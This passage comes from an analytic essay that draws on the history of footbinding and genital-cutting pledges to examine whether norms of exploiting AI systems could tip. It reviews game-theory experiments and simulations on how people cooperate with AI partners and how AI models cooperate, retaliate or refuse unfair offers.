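From the age of about six to eight, girls had to wear tight bandages that bent their toes under and forced the sole towards the heel. Footbinding was extremely painful, crippled them, and may have killed one in ten. It began at the imperial court and spread down through society, and by 1835 it affected 50% to 80% of women, depending on the area. Families always justified it by saying that a daughter needed bound feet to marry properly. Even parents who thought the practice useless felt they had to continue it, because a family that stopped alone would risk its daughter's marriage.

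The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and issued another edict in 1847. Both attempts failed. Influential scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century, also without apparent effect.

In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave members' daughters a pool of possible husbands. Other reformers took up the method, and a Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also explained the harm binding did and pointed out that no other country practised it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. A new government banned footbinding in 1912,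 and the ban worked in many places.

Mackie uses one of Schelling's diagrams to show how a pledge can work. A fairly small group of families can be better off if they give up footbinding together, even though their children have fewer people to marry. A larger number must give it up before everyone else wants to follow. As people learn about the harm, both numbers fall, and the families who have already pledged may then be enough to make the rest follow.

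A pledge to include AI would work somewhat differently in the example. If members kept meeting others at random, they would gain immediately only if they made up 45% of the population, but others would start to join at 22.5%. With 25% of people pledged, members would get 5.5 a round, which is less than the 5.9 they got before but more than the 5.4 excluders would get. Members would therefore take a small loss until enough others joined.

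The pledges may not have ended footbinding. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that almost none of the women in her surveys remembered hearing the campaign's message. She argues that footbinding declined because cheap factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replies that the two explanations are compatible and that the campaign could have reached rural people indirectly. A sudden collapse is consistent with footbinding having been a convention, but the rapid spread of factory goods might also have caused such a collapse.

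Better evidence for pledges comes from Senegal. Mackie later reported that villages there had devised the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting, without knowing about his article. The pledge succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and other villages nearby then made their own.

People's opinions can change long before their behaviour does. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students that Mackie cites, about 60% of both women and men thought female genital cutting should end. Yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Exclusion of AI could likewise look secure while most people would gladly give it up if others did.

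The comparison partly fails because parents who gave up footbinding spared their own daughters, whereas people who give up exclusion mainly benefit AI systems. If g is negative, no pledging group, however large, would be better off than before. Pledges to AI are also much harder to check. A family could see whether a prospective bride had bound feet, but someone who has promised an AI secure terms may be exploiting it secretly.

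### Lock-in through reliance on AI

Reliance on AI can itself become locked in. Hila models people who decide how much work to delegate to AI and how carefully to check the results. Delegating with little checking may make sense for each person, but if nearly everyone does it, shared standards of knowledge decline. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma and calls the outcome "sociotechnical lock-in". Open communication and institutional rules could prevent it by committing people to higher standards.

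Hila's argument is theoretical and does not address how people treat AI systems. Reliance on AI systems could also entrench exploitation, because firms would build their software, budgets and working methods around systems that have no guaranteed terms.

Such investments make switching costly. If moving to secure terms cost a person 0.6 a round in the case where an exploited AI produces 4, g would fall from 1.1 to 0.5, and the tipping share would rise from 22.5% to 37.5%. If it cost more than 1.1 a round, g would be negative and exploitation would become the long-run prediction. A firm that had built nothing around exploited AI would avoid most of this cost, so inclusion might spread first among new firms.

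## How people and AI systems behave in repeated games together

The calculations so far assume that people exploit an AI whenever they gain from it, and most also assume that the AI accepts a low wage. Experiments can test both assumptions, usually with games like the prisoner's dilemma in which the human players earn real money.

### Why people may miss a cooperative equilibrium

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann and Ben can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 0.5. But each of them has to choose a plan without knowing the other's. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability q that Ben will cooperate until she defects, and that otherwise he will always defect. Following the cooperative plan herself pays her more than always defecting only if

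q > (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At a δ of 0.5, cooperating is only as good for her as defecting, even if she is certain that Ben will cooperate. At 0.6, cooperating is better if he is more than 50% likely to cooperate, and at 0.9, a chance of about 6% is enough. Economists call this uncertainty about what the other player will do strategic uncertainty.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier experiments among people, including several by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. People cooperated more as they gained experience, and more when cooperation was risk-dominant, which here means that q is at most 50%.

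People may not cooperate even when a repeated game can make cooperation worthwhile. In an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler with a δ of 0.8, cooperating was the better plan for anyone who thought their partner was at least 40% likely to do the same. People cooperated in only 26% of rounds without communication, but in 79% when they could talk before the first round.

Replacing Ben with an AI does not change the equilibria, but it may change what Ann expects and how she feels about exploiting her partner.

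### People who meet an AI once

An AI can't punish people it will never meet again, so one-off games show how people treat AI when exploiting it carries no risk. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments with American online workers. The AI players cooperated as often as people had in the same games.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, for 70 points each, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Of the second players, 75% shared when the first player was a person and 34% shared when it was an AI. The second players had expected about as much trust from an AI as from a person, so low expectations of the AI don't explain the difference.

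| Game | Participants | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 403 in both roles | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final choice) | 326 in both roles | 43% | 22% |

In the stag hunt, unlike the other games, a player who defects on a cooperative partner earns less than by cooperating, 50 points instead of 100, and the partner gets nothing. The small drop in cooperation in this game could easily be due to chance, which suggests that people exploit AI for gain rather than for the pleasure of beating a machine.

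In the reciprocity game, the AI had already taken a risk to benefit the participant, with nothing to gain for itself. The participant could then split $2 equally with the AI or take the full amount, and 78% took the full amount. People who did this to an AI reported much less guilt than people who did it to a person.

The trust result is by far the strongest. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and on two-sided tests the differences in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. It is also unclear what the points meant to an AI that had no use for money. In further experiments, the researchers told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and second players in the trust game still exploited it.

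How people treat an AI seems to depend on whether a person gains from its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) compared several ways of handling a machine's payoffs in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated much more strongly when they knew a human would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew nobody would. This would help AI agents that work for human owners more than those that trade for themselves.

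Exploitation also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, 56% of second players shared with an AI and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI and 41% with a person. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

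The paper's conclusion that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan is slightly stronger than its data support. The ten-point gap in the trust game was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size could miss a real difference that large. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The researchers collected the Japanese data in mid-2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

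### People who meet an AI repeatedly

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people, mostly students at two British universities, play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Each player got 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got zero. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, far above the 35% needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Most participants played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew they were doing so. The AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

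| Partner | Chance to talk | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 76% |

Without chat, the AI cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, while people did so in about 58%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those.

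These defections usually cost people money, because the AI defected in return. Someone who cooperated with it throughout could expect 150 points a game, while someone who always defected could expect about 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each later round, of which there were four on average). Anwar and Georgalos nevertheless estimate that 40% of participants in the no-chat group played as if they always defected. Many seem to have learned from this, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

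One conversation had a larger effect than this experience. People used it to agree on a rule, which the AI then mostly followed. Further conversations had almost no additional effect, probably because the AI rarely defected first, which left little to repair.

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. These results give no evidence that people treat an AI worse than a person when they can talk to it.

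The experiment had no group where people played each other without chat, so it can't show whether the 49% is unusually low. The no-chat group also came from a different university from the two groups that talked to the AI, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. All the results come from one model with one set of instructions.

People may also ignore a partner's identity when they can't tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a simple program, which they labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by half and the four members shared it equally, so each token put in returned only 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it. Participants saw the group's total but not who had given what.

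Among the 236 participants in the final sample, the label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. People responded to how much the group had given in the previous round. Nearly a fifth of them had doubted that their group was as described, but excluding these participants did not change the result. The experiment provides little evidence about groups in which people can see how each member treats an AI.

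### Whether AI systems retaliate

Whether a player benefits from exploiting an AI depends on how the AI responds, and models have differed widely. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found earlier language models unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and less inclined than people to retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Akata and others in which GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection.

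GPT-5.2 was also harsh when it could not talk. It almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended. People punished for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average and often let a defection pass.

With chat before every round, the AI threatened often but punished less reliably. Partners defected after 108 of the threats, and the player who made the threat carried it out only half the time. Anwar and Georgalos count only about 14 threats by people among the roughly 560 in that treatment, so most of the empty threats must have been the AI's. The paper nevertheless presents the result as people bluffing.

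Unreliable punishment can still deter people. In this game, a player who defects gains 7 points at once, but loses 13 points in every later round if the other player retaliates permanently, or 52 in total on average. An AI that responded to just one in seven defections with permanent retaliation would make exploitation unprofitable, as long as people knew that it would.

People may treat an AI worse if it never retaliates. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents that act fairly can get as much cooperation from people as human partners do, but those that act selfishly or altruistically do not.

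### What makes newer models cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well different arrangements produce cooperation between AI agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against every combination of partners. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

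In a single round with no added arrangements, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The researchers then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile: playing repeatedly with the same partner, changing partners every round but seeing each new partner's record, handing the decision to a mediator, and signing contracts that moved points between players. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

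The table shows average results on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results for a simulated population in which users kept switching to the models that earned most.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
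| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these arrangements allows both full cooperation, if the players use suitable strategies, and continued defection. The large differences in scores therefore come from how the models played.

Contracts worked best, which fits Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems make enforceable ones. Reputation worked worst, and giving the models more information about partners' past dealings made it less effective. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Models like these would probably be bad at protecting each other by shunning anyone with a record of cheating AI systems.

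The models' behaviour also varied with the game. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game against Anwar and Georgalos's participants, but it often defected in the first round of Tewolde and colleagues' repeated public goods game. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. This is consistent with the theory, because cooperation in their version needs a δ of only 0.5. They ran each combination of models just three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing.

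*CoopEval* leaves open whether AI agents settle into an equilibrium if they play for long enough. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that their play gets close to an equilibrium of the repeated game if they learn their opponents' strategies from past play and come to respond nearly as well as possible to what they have learned.

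Kang distinguishes agents that plan ahead from agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it. The second kind can reach an equilibrium of the stage game, such as mutual defection, but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. Simulations in which one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played five repeated games against copies of itself supported this.

An AI earning 1.1 a round from Ann would therefore have to plan ahead to hold out for a better wage. Kang's proof doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach, so it doesn't rule out an exploitative one.

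### AI systems that refuse unfair offers

Simulations can also explore how AI agents might change the way people treat each other. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses. The model has 100 simulated people who propose and 100 who receive. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and receivers either refuse 10% or accept anything. People occasionally copy someone in the same role who earned more.

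Song and colleagues then add AI agents with fixed behaviour. Adding AI receivers that refuse low offers makes the simulated people fairer much more effectively than adding AI proposers that always offer half. One strict receiver is enough when people copy success only weakly. About 58 are needed when people copy it very strongly, and in that case generous proposers on their own have no effect. Strict receivers work better because they make low offers unprofitable, while generous proposers pay undemanding receivers just as much as demanding ones, so nobody has a reason to become more demanding.

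Even fewer AI proposers can produce fairness if they offer half only to receivers they predict would refuse anything less, because this rewards people who insist on a fair share.

The model suggests that AI systems can achieve more by refusing bad terms than by setting a good example. But proposers in the model make the same offer to everyone. If people could offer 50% to other people and 10% to AI systems, the AI receivers' refusals would no longer protect human receivers, and might not protect the AI receivers either if their owners made them accept. The model also contains no real people, and each pair of players meets only once.

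The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes another simulation, by Hintze and Adami, in which AI agents that mimicked other players made it easier for cooperation to take hold in a public goods game.

### What the results suggest about g

The experimenters fixed the payoffs in advance, so none of these experiments measured how much an AI produces when people exploit it. That amount determined the sign of g in the worked example. The results do show two other things that can change g.

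Whether people gain by exploiting an AI depends partly on whether it retaliates. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, cooperating with the AI earns a player 30 points a round. Always defecting earns 37 a round if the AI never retaliates, but only 21 on average if it defects in return from the second round on. In effect, g (here, the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from always defecting) is −7 against a forgiving AI and 9 against one that retaliates. Developers decide how forgiving a model is, so they can change whether people gain by exploiting it. They may also prefer to build one that never minds poor terms.

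People's feelings also affect g, since payoffs can include more than money. In the American trust game, 34% of second players gave up 60 cents to share with an AI that could do nothing for them in return. For those people g was positive, even though fair dealing lowered their earnings. In Japan the share was 56%. Such people could be the beginning of a committed minority like those in the naming experiments, but giving up 60 cents once is a much smaller sacrifice than paying an AI fairly every day.

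For most American participants, g was negative when the AI couldn't retaliate. AI systems that people expect to meet only once, or that can't remember being cheated, would therefore have to rely on law or other people for protection.

### Whether people punish each other over AI

Much less is known about L, the other quantity that exclusion depends on. None of the results described here show how people treat someone who has been fair or unfair to an AI.

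The closest work may be *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023). Its five studies, with 7,917 people, put machines into a simplified society of helpers, people who need help, punishers, and people who decide whom to trust. Humans and machines gained different amounts of trust by following the society's norms. A 2025 paper by Makovi and others, cited in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, found that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they assume to be machines. Punishment could therefore protect AI systems, but only if people chose to use it that way.

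A direct test would put people into groups for many rounds. In each round, everyone would deal with an AI, see how another member of the group had recently treated it, and then play a prisoner's dilemma with that person. Researchers would count how often people defected on partners who had given the AI good terms and on partners who had exploited it.

The earlier calculations give thresholds to compare the results with. Suppose each person has one meeting with another human per round. When an exploited AI produces 4, exclusion would hold only if more than 55% of partners shunned people who include AI. When it produces 7, inclusion would hold only if more than 95% shunned people who exploit AI.

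Researchers could hide people's treatment of the AI from some groups to see whether people behave differently when nobody can punish them. In other groups, a person could receive the AI's earnings, which would separate concern for the AI from concern for its owner. Running the experiment in both the United States and Japan would show whether people who feel guilty about exploiting an AI are more willing to punish others who do so.
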